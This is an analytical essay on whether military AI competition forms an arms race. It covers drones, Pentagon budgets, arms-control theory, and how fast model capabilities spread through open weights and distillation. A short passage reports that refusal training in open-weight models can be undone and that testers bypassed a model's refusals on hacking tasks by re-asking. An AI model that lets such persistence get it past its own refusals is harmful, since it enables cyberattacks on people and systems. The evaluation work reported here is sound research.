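# Military AI arms races and how they differ from nuclear and conventional ones

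## Military AI and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, operate or use. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define it by the institution that builds or runs the system, such as the US armed forces or China's People's Liberation Army. This definition covers ordinary software, such as a commercial language model that helps a staff officer compare two plans, as well as the image recogniser in an attack drone. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likens AI to the computer and the internal combustion engine, which are general-purpose technologies, and contrasts it with discrete ones such as missiles.

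States that adopt military AI see their rivals doing the same, and the usual comparison is with the Cold War nuclear arms race. One reason for the comparison, according to Fujimoto and Benz, is that nuclear weapons offer the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits that each could verify. Whether that record is a useful guide to AI depends on what the two technologies have in common.

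### What armed forces use AI for

One military use of AI is guiding a weapon to its target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a small attack drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot steered the drone using its camera feed, selected a car that an employee was driving, and let go of the stick after the monitor flashed red. The drone then flew itself to the car. The company's head of testing values the system because it is hard to jam, and he insists that humans select the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the system.

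In some newer drones, the software also makes the final choice of target. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drones only to fly to the station, and that the software on board then picked the exact object to hit, such as propane tanks. *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (Meduza, 2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, none of the six or so in the group was transmitting, and the code on a minicomputer showed what kinds of target the software could recognise and attack. Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war, though reporters photographed the computer modules in two wrecks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three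 Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. The Ukrainian pattern, in which a person chooses the target and the software completes the attack, is still more common.

Target selection and decision support mostly happen on screens, far from the weapon. The US military's main tool for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and data from separate systems and speeds up finding and assigning targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports, from a Pentagon official's remarks, that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000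 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the strikes would have happened without Maven.

The current American example of AI for command and planning is Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI won the prototype contract in March 2025, with a software platform from the arms maker Anduril and a language model from Microsoft, and that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would get the system first. Thunderforge uses AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task of many steps with little prompting. Several agents criticise a draft war plan in parallel and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. By October 2026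 both commands were using agents for planning and simulation. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of defence news, cites a test in which planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster with no loss of quality, but the figure came with an eBook from Scale AI, which sells the product, and the digest does not name the testers. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, including campaign planning, according to its AI office's website, ai.mil.

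Cyber operations are the fourth use. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a unit called Task Force Lexington to build agents for particular jobs, starting with a handful such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the unit had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents practise in a sealed-off test network before working inside the Army's part of the military network, where human operators check their work and retrain them before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that no agent had yet strayed and that the plan is to loosen the restrictions step by step.

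### Recipe, file and machine

People tend to use "the algorithm" for both a drone's image recogniser and a planning system that contains a large language model. Both are trained models, though outwardly they have little in common. The term obscures much that matters for arms control, so it helps to break it down into its parts.

An algorithm is a series of steps that turns an input into an output. In older software, a programmer writes out every step. Nobody can write out the steps for recognising a tank from any angle and through smoke, so developers of modern AI write a procedure for learning instead. They start with a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The computer takes the numbers that make up the input (for a camera image, the brightness of each dot), multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, adjusts the sums slightly and uses them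 as the input to the next round. The last round produces an answer, such as "tank" or "no tank".

At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the answer with the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with other examples, often many millions of times. The trained model is a file of numbers, the model weights, along with a fairly short program that does the arithmetic in the right order. Whoever holds the file can run the model, which means feeding in a new image or question and doing the arithmetic once, with no further learning.

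Training and running an AI model both take compute, the processing power that chips supply, but the amounts vary enormously. Developers train the largest language models in data centres full of specialised chips, while a drone's recogniser has to run on chips the drone can carry. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, told NPR that his company's AI is very different from the kind that runs in data centres and powers Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic.

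"The algorithm" consists of a method, a file and the hardware that runs it. The method covers the network's design and training, and should probably include the training data, in this case hours of combat footage. The file contains the network's weights, and the hardware can be a single chip or a hall full of them. At the test outside Kyiv, the head of testing pointed at the drone's microcomputer and joked, "All of the mind is here." The microcomputer did contain the weights and the chip that ran them, but the method had stayed with the engineers.

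The parts of a military AI system can also end up with different parties. The minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry notes that buyers can get it through resale markets. Meduza reports that because the Russians had not encrypted the minicomputer, Ukrainian experts could read its code and view the terrain images that kept the drone on course. The Pentagon has more difficulty obtaining the hardware. It cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, named compute as one of its biggest challenges, Harper reports. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-operated data centres under the name AI Arsenal.

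### Arms control, verification and strategic stability

Arms control is diplomacy that limits which weapons states may develop, test, produce, deploy or use, in order to make war less likely or less destructive. Enemies can agree to it because both sides may be better off under a limit than without one. Fujimoto and Benz take this point, that war is not a zero-sum game, from the economist Thomas Schelling. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

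Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For nuclear weapons, that evidence came largely from physical measurements by satellites or on-site instruments. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI yet, because no method of examining a model gives results that experts everywhere would accept as proof of what it will do.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have no strong reason to attack first or to rush into building more weapons. Between nuclear powers, it came to depend on second-strike capability, the ability to survive an attack and retaliate, because an attacker who expects to be destroyed in return gains nothing by going first. Crisis stability is a narrower condition in which neither side would gain by striking first or escalating once a confrontation has begun.

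### The three differences

Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, concisely states the claim that AI does not fit the nuclear pattern. Henry Kissinger was national security adviser and then secretary of state when the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first arms limitation agreements. Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. Both had worked on nuclear issues before turning to AI, and much of their article is nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that alone would hold atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. At their peak the two arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons. Yet the superpowers also agreed on limits that suited both of them, including a 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences, because a state with good enough defences might be tempted to strike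 first.

Kissinger and Allison used this history to warn that the 2023 proposals to pause AI development, abolish the technology or put it under a world body repeat nuclear-era schemes that failed. Like those schemes, each proposal would require the leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power has ever forgone a new technology while it feared that a competitor might use it to threaten its survival. They then named three differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

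The first difference is that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Kissinger and Allison listed Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a handful of smaller startups, and judged them far ahead of anything inside a government. These firms also compete with one another for the lead. Kissinger and Allison argued that the firms are certain to give national interests too little weight when they trade risk against reward.

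One proposed difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that "AI is digital." Nuclear weapons were hard to make and needed complex infrastructure, from uranium enrichment to bomb design. They were also physical objects that a rival could count, and limits became possible where states could verify what their adversaries were doing. On this account, AI doesn't allow such counting and verification, because the major advances take place "in the minds of human beings", the applications develop in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly observe deployment.

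Fujimoto and Benz, who summarise the three differences for AI researchers, word this one slightly differently, placing the advances "in small laboratories and computing clusters". Kissinger and Allison's original emphasises ideas, while their paraphrase adds computing hardware. Elsewhere, though, Kissinger and Allison also discuss hardware. They called the United States and China the only two countries with the talent, research institutes and "mass computing capacity" to train the most sophisticated models, and they wanted a US national commission to propose continuous assessment of the computing power that such training needs.

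The third difference is speed. Arms control developed over decades. The treaties that limited or reduced American and Soviet (later Russian) missile launchers date from 1972, 1979, 1991 and 2010. Kissinger and Allison wrote that AI is advancing and spreading too fast for lengthy negotiations. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the state of the art may have moved on while diplomats are still talking. Kissinger and Allison also argued that restraints have to come before each society builds AI into its security structure, by which they meant before machines begin to set their own objectives. They cited experts who expected machines to begin doing so within five years.

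Even so, they still supported arms control and thought the lessons of the nuclear age, once adapted, were the best guidance available. They urged Presidents Biden and Xi to meet soon for private talks on AI, advised by a joint group of scientists. In the longer run, they hoped for an international agency comparable to the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

The claim raises several questions that must be answered before judging how much the comparison with nuclear weapons supports. The first is whether there is a military AI race at all, with rivals building up unusually fast and in response to each other. If AI is digital, how easily can a rival copy an algorithm, how soon does the copy become outdated, and who has the means to use it? If nobody can count military AI, each side has to guess at the other's strength, and a bad guess might feed the fear of a decisive lead. Speed matters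 both in negotiations and on the battlefield, where faster decisions could turn a confrontation into a war. In a race, states might also field weapons before they finish testing them, a concern that can be checked against armed forces' testing records. The questions about arms control are what made nuclear agreements verifiable, whether AI really lacks that feature, whether inspectors could count chips and data centres instead of warheads, and what rules on using military AI could achieve where limits on owning it fail.

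## Is the competition an arms race?

An arms race occurs when two or more rivals build up their military power unusually fast, each in response to the other. People have applied the phrase to AI since at least 2015, when AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global AI arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a US under secretary of defense, said there might be such a race but the United States was not in it yet, as Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race". Whether the phrase is accurate depends on the definition and on what one counts.

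### Races in spending, numbers and quality

Scharre builds his case on a strict definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979. Wallace required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by the military competition itself and not by unrelated domestic factors. The states also had to be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depended heavily on each other. By Wallace's figures, military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but rapid growth beyond the normal rate is a common criterion.

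Wallace wanted the definition for a statistical test. Among 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, he found that 23 of the 28 that arose during an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of states, and Paul Diehl, who counted the cases again in 1983, found a much weaker link. So even if a competition clearly met Wallace's definition, that would not show that it was likely to end in war.

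In a 1958 essay, Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races from qualitative ones. In a quantitative race, each side builds more of the weapons both already have, while in a qualitative race, each side tries to replace its weapons with better kinds. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War involved both. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much faster and better armed than its predecessors that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet. Germany could then compete from a nearly level start, and the two countries raced to build more dreadnoughts than each other.

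Huntington thought that races in quantity were more likely to end in war than races in quality. A race in quantity costs more every year, so leaders eventually look for a way out, either by agreement or by fighting. In a race in quality, a new invention gives the side that is behind another chance to catch up, and total spending need not rise. If he was right, states could compete hard over military AI without the growth in spending that Wallace looked for.

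### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Call one state's stock of arms x and its rival's y. If both sides behave alike, the model is a pair of mirror-image equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's stock of arms grows. The term ky represents fear, because a state arms faster the more arms its rival has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax represents cost, which slows the buildup more as the state's own stock grows. The constant g covers the grievances and ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

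Suppose that k = 0.2, a = 0.3 and g = 1 for both sides, and that both start with no arms. Each side at first adds 1 unit a year. When both have 5 units, fear adds 1, cost takes away 1.5 and grievance adds 1, so the rate falls to 0.5 units a year. At 10 units each, the sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the build-up stops. If a crisis pushed both sides up to 20, cost would outweigh the other two terms and the stocks would shrink back towards 10. If k were 0.4 instead, fear would always add more than cost took away, and the build-up would never stop.

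| Arms on each side | Yearly change if k = 0.2 | Yearly change if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | +2 |
| 20 | −1 | +3 |

After 30 years, each side has about 9.5 units in the calmer case and about 190 in the other, where growth never stops. The outcomes differ because k is smaller than a in the first case and larger in the second. In the general version, where the two states have different coefficients, arms levels settle if the product of the two cost terms exceeds the product of the two fear terms.

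In Richardson's equations, x and y must be quantities. He used money, and the equations fitted the military budgets of the European alliances from 1909 to 1913 quite well. Battleships or warheads would also work, because ten count for roughly twice as much as five. Algorithms have no such unit. A force that copies one file of model weights onto a thousand drones still has one algorithm, and if its engineers replace that file with a better one, its strength jumps although the number of files stays the same. The cost term also fits poorly, because storing another copy costs almost nothing, although running it takes compute.

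The term ky has a further problem, because a state can react only to the arms it believes its rival has. In the calm example above, suppose each side believes the other's stock is twice its real size. Each then reacts as if k were 0.4, and arms that would have settled at 10 grow without limit. With these numbers, any estimate above one and a half times the real size has the same effect. Satellites could keep such errors small for missile silos. Richardson's equations still suit the drones that carry the software, which armies buy by the unit, but we can't learn much from them about the software.

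### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre, who was director of studies at CNAS when he wrote, flatly denied that there was an AI arms race. He first argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. States may well be racing to adopt it across their economies, and he expects the larger advantages to come from that adoption. He points to industrialisation, during which Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

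People who want quite different policies make the same argument. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also treat AI as a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, in a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and deny the technology to China, while Scharre wants rivals to look for ways to cooperate on the risks.

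I would be a mistake, though, to conclude much from generality alone.

Comparing AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology, shows that AI as a whole is too broad for states to race in, but they may still be racing to build particular weapons that use it. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, even though the steel and steam engines in them were general-purpose technologies.

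In his other argument, Scharre applies Wallace's test. He accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable in strength and linked in their policies, but finds that AI does not meet the spending criterion. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons.

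Wallace's threshold concerns how fast total military spending grows, so AI's 0.7% share of the Pentagon's budget can't be compared with it directly. But if the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in a single year, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%. Scharre's conclusion was sound for 2021, but it depended on AI's share of the budget, which could change.

Scharre proposes calling the competition a security dilemma instead of an arms race. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds. Robert Jervis defined the dilemma in a 1978 article by observing that many of the means by which a state seeks security "decrease the security of others". Such a dilemma can arise without abnormal military budgets. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on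 gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant military advantage. Scharre sees a similar danger in a competition for speed, where each side automates to keep up with the other.

Jervis also explained that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. A fortress threatens nobody at a distance, so building one need not alarm a neighbour. Software that finds targets helps both defenders and attackers, so a rival who sees it in service learns little about its owner's plans. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, adds that making a rival less secure can sometimes be sensible, for instance if it deters an attack; the harm comes from the rival's response.

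### The 2027 drone request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office set up in 2025 to buy drones faster. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

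The sum is about 3.6% of the request, five times the share that Scharre gave for AI research. Bloomberg Government puts the whole request at 42% above the current year's budget, which implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion. The increase for DAWG alone would therefore raise total military spending by about 5%, roughly the difference between Wallace's normal growth rate and the rate he associated with an arms race.

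Much of the increase, however, comes from a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brings all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, under one office for the first time. A fairer baseline is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Against that baseline, the request is about a fourfold increase rather than a 240-fold one. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money, with an option to spend it in two. Spread evenly, that is less than $11 billion a year over five years, or about $27 billion a year over two.

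Most of the money would buy things other than AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of it:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

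Collaborative autonomy, presumably the technology that lets drones work together, is the budget line closest to AI. It makes up 0.3% of the $1.5 trillion request, a smaller share than AI research had in 2020. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because some of the drones in the other lines will carry AI and the Pentagon also funds AI and data infrastructure elsewhere. But most of the $54.6 billion is for aircraft, interceptors and supplies, so it is a poor measure of spending on military AI.

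The plan's drone purchases look like Huntington's race in quantity. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke in October of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in the years to come. The Army has a $1 billion programme for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. But the plan also involves competition in quality. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told reporters that drones now change within weeks. He defended paying for DAWG with research money on the grounds that the Pentagon won't be buying the same design year after year.

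### What Congress had approved by December 2026

The Pentagon can spend the money it requested only if Congress approves it. It sought $1.15 trillion through the regular budget and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the $350 billion included "a big chunk for autonomous systems". *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports Michael saying that, without the reconciliation money, the department would consider cutting expensive traditional weapons to protect drone funding.

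The House Appropriations Committee's defence bill, which was in line with the regular request, had $1 billion for DAWG, according to Insinna (2026), in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*. That is also the difference between the $54.6 billion for the group and the $53.6 billion that officials announced for drones and autonomy, so nearly all the rest probably depended on the separate reconciliation bill. Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion through reconciliation in October, though Oliverio cautions that it may not be the same money. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion for the group, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*.

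By then the reconciliation bill was in trouble. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion version was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy and spending ceilings but provides no money, leaves out the $350 billion, according to Carter's *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (2026).

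Meanwhile, the Pentagon was operating under a stopgap law that froze its spending until 11 December (Hadley, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, 2026). On 8 December the House committee introduced another stopgap, to run until 19 March 2027 (Smith, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, 2026). It came with full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the rest of defence. As of 8 December, Congress had not approved the increase for DAWG, and the two committees' bills offered only a small part of it.

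Without the $350 billion, the American budget would grow by about 9% before adjusting for inflation, from $1.06 trillion this year to $1.15 trillion. That is a little under Wallace's threshold. Pentagon officials put the rise in general funding at 22.6%, apparently because they left this year's one-time money out of the comparison. Whether the United States meets its half of Wallace's test therefore depends on the accounting.

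### Chinese and Russian spending

Wallace's test must also be applied to a second state, and the evidence for China is much poorer. China announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget for 2025, the same percentage as in each of the two previous years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which adds spending that the official budget omits, estimated that Chinese military spending reached $314 billion in 2024, up 7% after inflation. The Pentagon's report on China's military that year gave a range of $330 billion to $450 billion. The level of spending is therefore uncertain by more than $100 billion, although the growth rate is probably somewhat better known. That growth rate is above the one Wallace treated as normal and below the one he counted as an arms race, and its steadiness suggests a long-term plan more than a reaction to any American programme.

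Public estimates of China's spending on military AI are rough and old. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 that the People's Liberation Army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The published procurement notices they used leave out secret purchases, and the figure predates the large language models that armed forces now use. It also can't show whether China has matched the American push into drones.

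Russia's military spending grew at an arms-race pace in 2024, rising by 38% to $149 billion, or 7.1% of GDP, by SIPRI's estimate. But Russia was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine, and most of that money went to replacing losses and paying soldiers. Much of the budget is secret, so outsiders can't say with confidence how much went to AI.

### Which definitions the competition meets

By Wallace's criteria, the United States and China were not in an arms race in December 2026. He required both sides' figures to grow abnormally at the same time, and while the American figure is close to the threshold or past it, the Chinese one falls short. The cause of the American growth is also doubtful. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first among the threats, but it also cites thin munitions stocks after the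 operations of 2026. Officials who explained the drone request talked about Ukraine, and Rogers spoke of a budget shortfall left by Venezuela and Iran. Learning from other countries' wars is a form of modernisation, which Wallace distinguished from arms racing.

A race in quality is a better description, though there is little public evidence of each side responding to the other's AI. The clearest example is the exchange between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine responded to jamming with drones that finish the flight on their own, and Russia has since flown drones that carry no antennas. Each innovation makes the other side's defences less useful within months. Huntington, however, applied the term "arms race" only to peacetime, so his definition excludes competition between two countries already at war.

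Jervis's security dilemma fits the competition best. It requires only that one state's precautions make another less safe and that the other responds, so there is no need to set a budget threshold or count algorithms. The United States and China plainly worry about each other's military AI, regardless of what their recorded spending shows. If Congress pays for millions of drones and China responds by ordering them on the same scale, the two countries will also be in a race in quantity, which outsiders will be able to count.

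## How algorithms are copied, how fast they age and who can use them

Outsiders can count drones because each needs its own motor, battery and frame. But the trained model that steers them is a file, so an army with one copy can make a thousand the same day. Comparing a model with a nuclear warhead and a warship shows which features of older arms races also apply to software.

### The cost of a second copy

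A state that has built one warhead needs more plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build another. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and a reactor has to produce that much again for each new bomb. Warships are also expensive to duplicate. The US Navy's first two Ford-class aircraft carriers cost about $13 billion each, although the second largely reused the first one's design.

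Nearly all the cost of a model comes from producing the first copy. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts the compute for training a leading language model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. If training costs $300 million, that is $300,000 per copy for 1,000 copies and $300 per copy for a million. The copies themselves cost almost nothing to make. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

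Running the copies does cost money, because each one needs compute. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the cost of having several models attack a simulated company network. A long attempt cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese. Those are small sums for one attack, but an armed force that wants thousands of agents working around the clock has to own or rent the chips.

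### How a rival gets the capability

Publishing an algorithm lets others copy it. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, in a public paper, and developers everywhere built on it. Bomb designs also spread, through leaks. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union didn't test its copy until August 1949, largely because it had to produce the plutonium first.

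Anyone can download the weights of a finished open-weight model, then run and modify it, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. AISI points out that release is irreversible. The developer can no longer monitor users, block them or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

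A thief can also copy the file, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public message board about a week after Meta released them to approved researchers only. In war, an enemy can also recover files from wreckage, as Ukrainian experts did with the Zaporizhzhia drones. A single captured drone with readable storage could supply a recogniser for a whole fleet, whereas capturing a warship yields only that ship.

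Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's ability. It requires neither a leak nor a break-in, because the developer can send the stronger model, the teacher, many questions through its ordinary public service and save the answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, adjusting the weights to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's. The saved answers replace examples that people would otherwise have to write and check. If the teacher also shows its reasoning, the student can learn to imitate that.

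Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford distillation experiment that turned a finished Llama model into one called Alpaca for $600. The money paid for 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model and a short extra round of training. He compares this with $82,000 for training Llama, which makes distillation look cheaper than it was, because Alpaca also relied on the training Meta had already paid for. The experiment did show that a developer with a decent model can improve it very cheaply using another company's answers.

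Scharre (2026), in the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future*, describes the United States and China as essentially equal in AI technology and attributes much of this to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as Chinese companies that do this with American models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities. Elbaum cites results from Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. The gap there between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index.

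Distillation probably contributed to that, but published methods and the work of China's own researchers could have too, and neither essay separates these causes. Arena measures what users like, which is only loosely related to what a war planner needs. Distilling a model requires querying it, so Scharre expects that restricting the release of the most capable models would slow distillation but not stop it.

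### Measuring the lag

Analysts usually measure the spread of capability with open-weight models, because outsiders can test them. They take the best open-weight model's score, find when a closed model first scored as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability, as does the research group Epoch AI, whose page *Open-weight models* lists its measurements since early 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

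AISI and Barry have both run cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI published Barry's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 tests, separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | December 2026 | 93 days |
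| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo (United States) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (China) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
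| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests give the strongest reason to doubt the short figures, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. Military work includes many tasks that nobody outside has practised on, so eight to ten months may be the better estimate there. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, but it warned that open-weight models might not match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Barry's later figure falls at the top of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so it's hard to tell whether the gap has widened again.

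Every figure in the table compares models that people outside the laboratories could use. Laboratories hold back some of their strongest models for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of the risk of cyberattacks, so the gap to the best model in existence is longer than the table shows. The figures also don't cover the recognition software on drones or any models the People's Liberation Army runs on its own networks.

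### How long a lead lasts

Leads in earlier arms races lasted years. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, and Germany's first comparable battleship, the Nassau, followed in October 1909. By the measures above, anyone can download a model that matches a leading closed one within three to ten months of the closed model's release.

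Nuclear and conventional weapons also keep their value for longer than AI models. The Minuteman III missile has been in service since 1970, and the US Navy plans to use each Ford-class carrier for about 50 years. A warhead loses little value when a rival builds a better one, because it can still destroy a city. A model's file never wears out, but much of its value depends on what the other side has and does. An image recogniser trained to spot tanks becomes less accurate when the enemy changes how its tanks look.

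*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, gives examples of tricks that can fool military AI. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that mask body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Developers respond to such tricks with updates, and Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes battlefield software that they improved during the fighting, in days rather than months.

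A lag in months can correspond to a large or a small difference in ability, depending on how fast the field moves. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If D is the doubling time and L the lag, the leader handles tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With L = 4.4 and D = 5.5, the factor is 1.74. When the best closed model can do a task that takes a person 12 hours, the best open-weight model can do one that takes about 7 hours. The lead matters most for tasks between those lengths, because both models can do the shorter ones.

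The same formula complicates one of Scharre's arguments. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the gap in military technology between the two sides averaged less than three years, and takes this to mean that most wars are fought between rough equals. In AI, a three-year lag would mean a factor of more than 90 if the doubling continued, so the two sides would not be rough equals. The present gap is far smaller than that.

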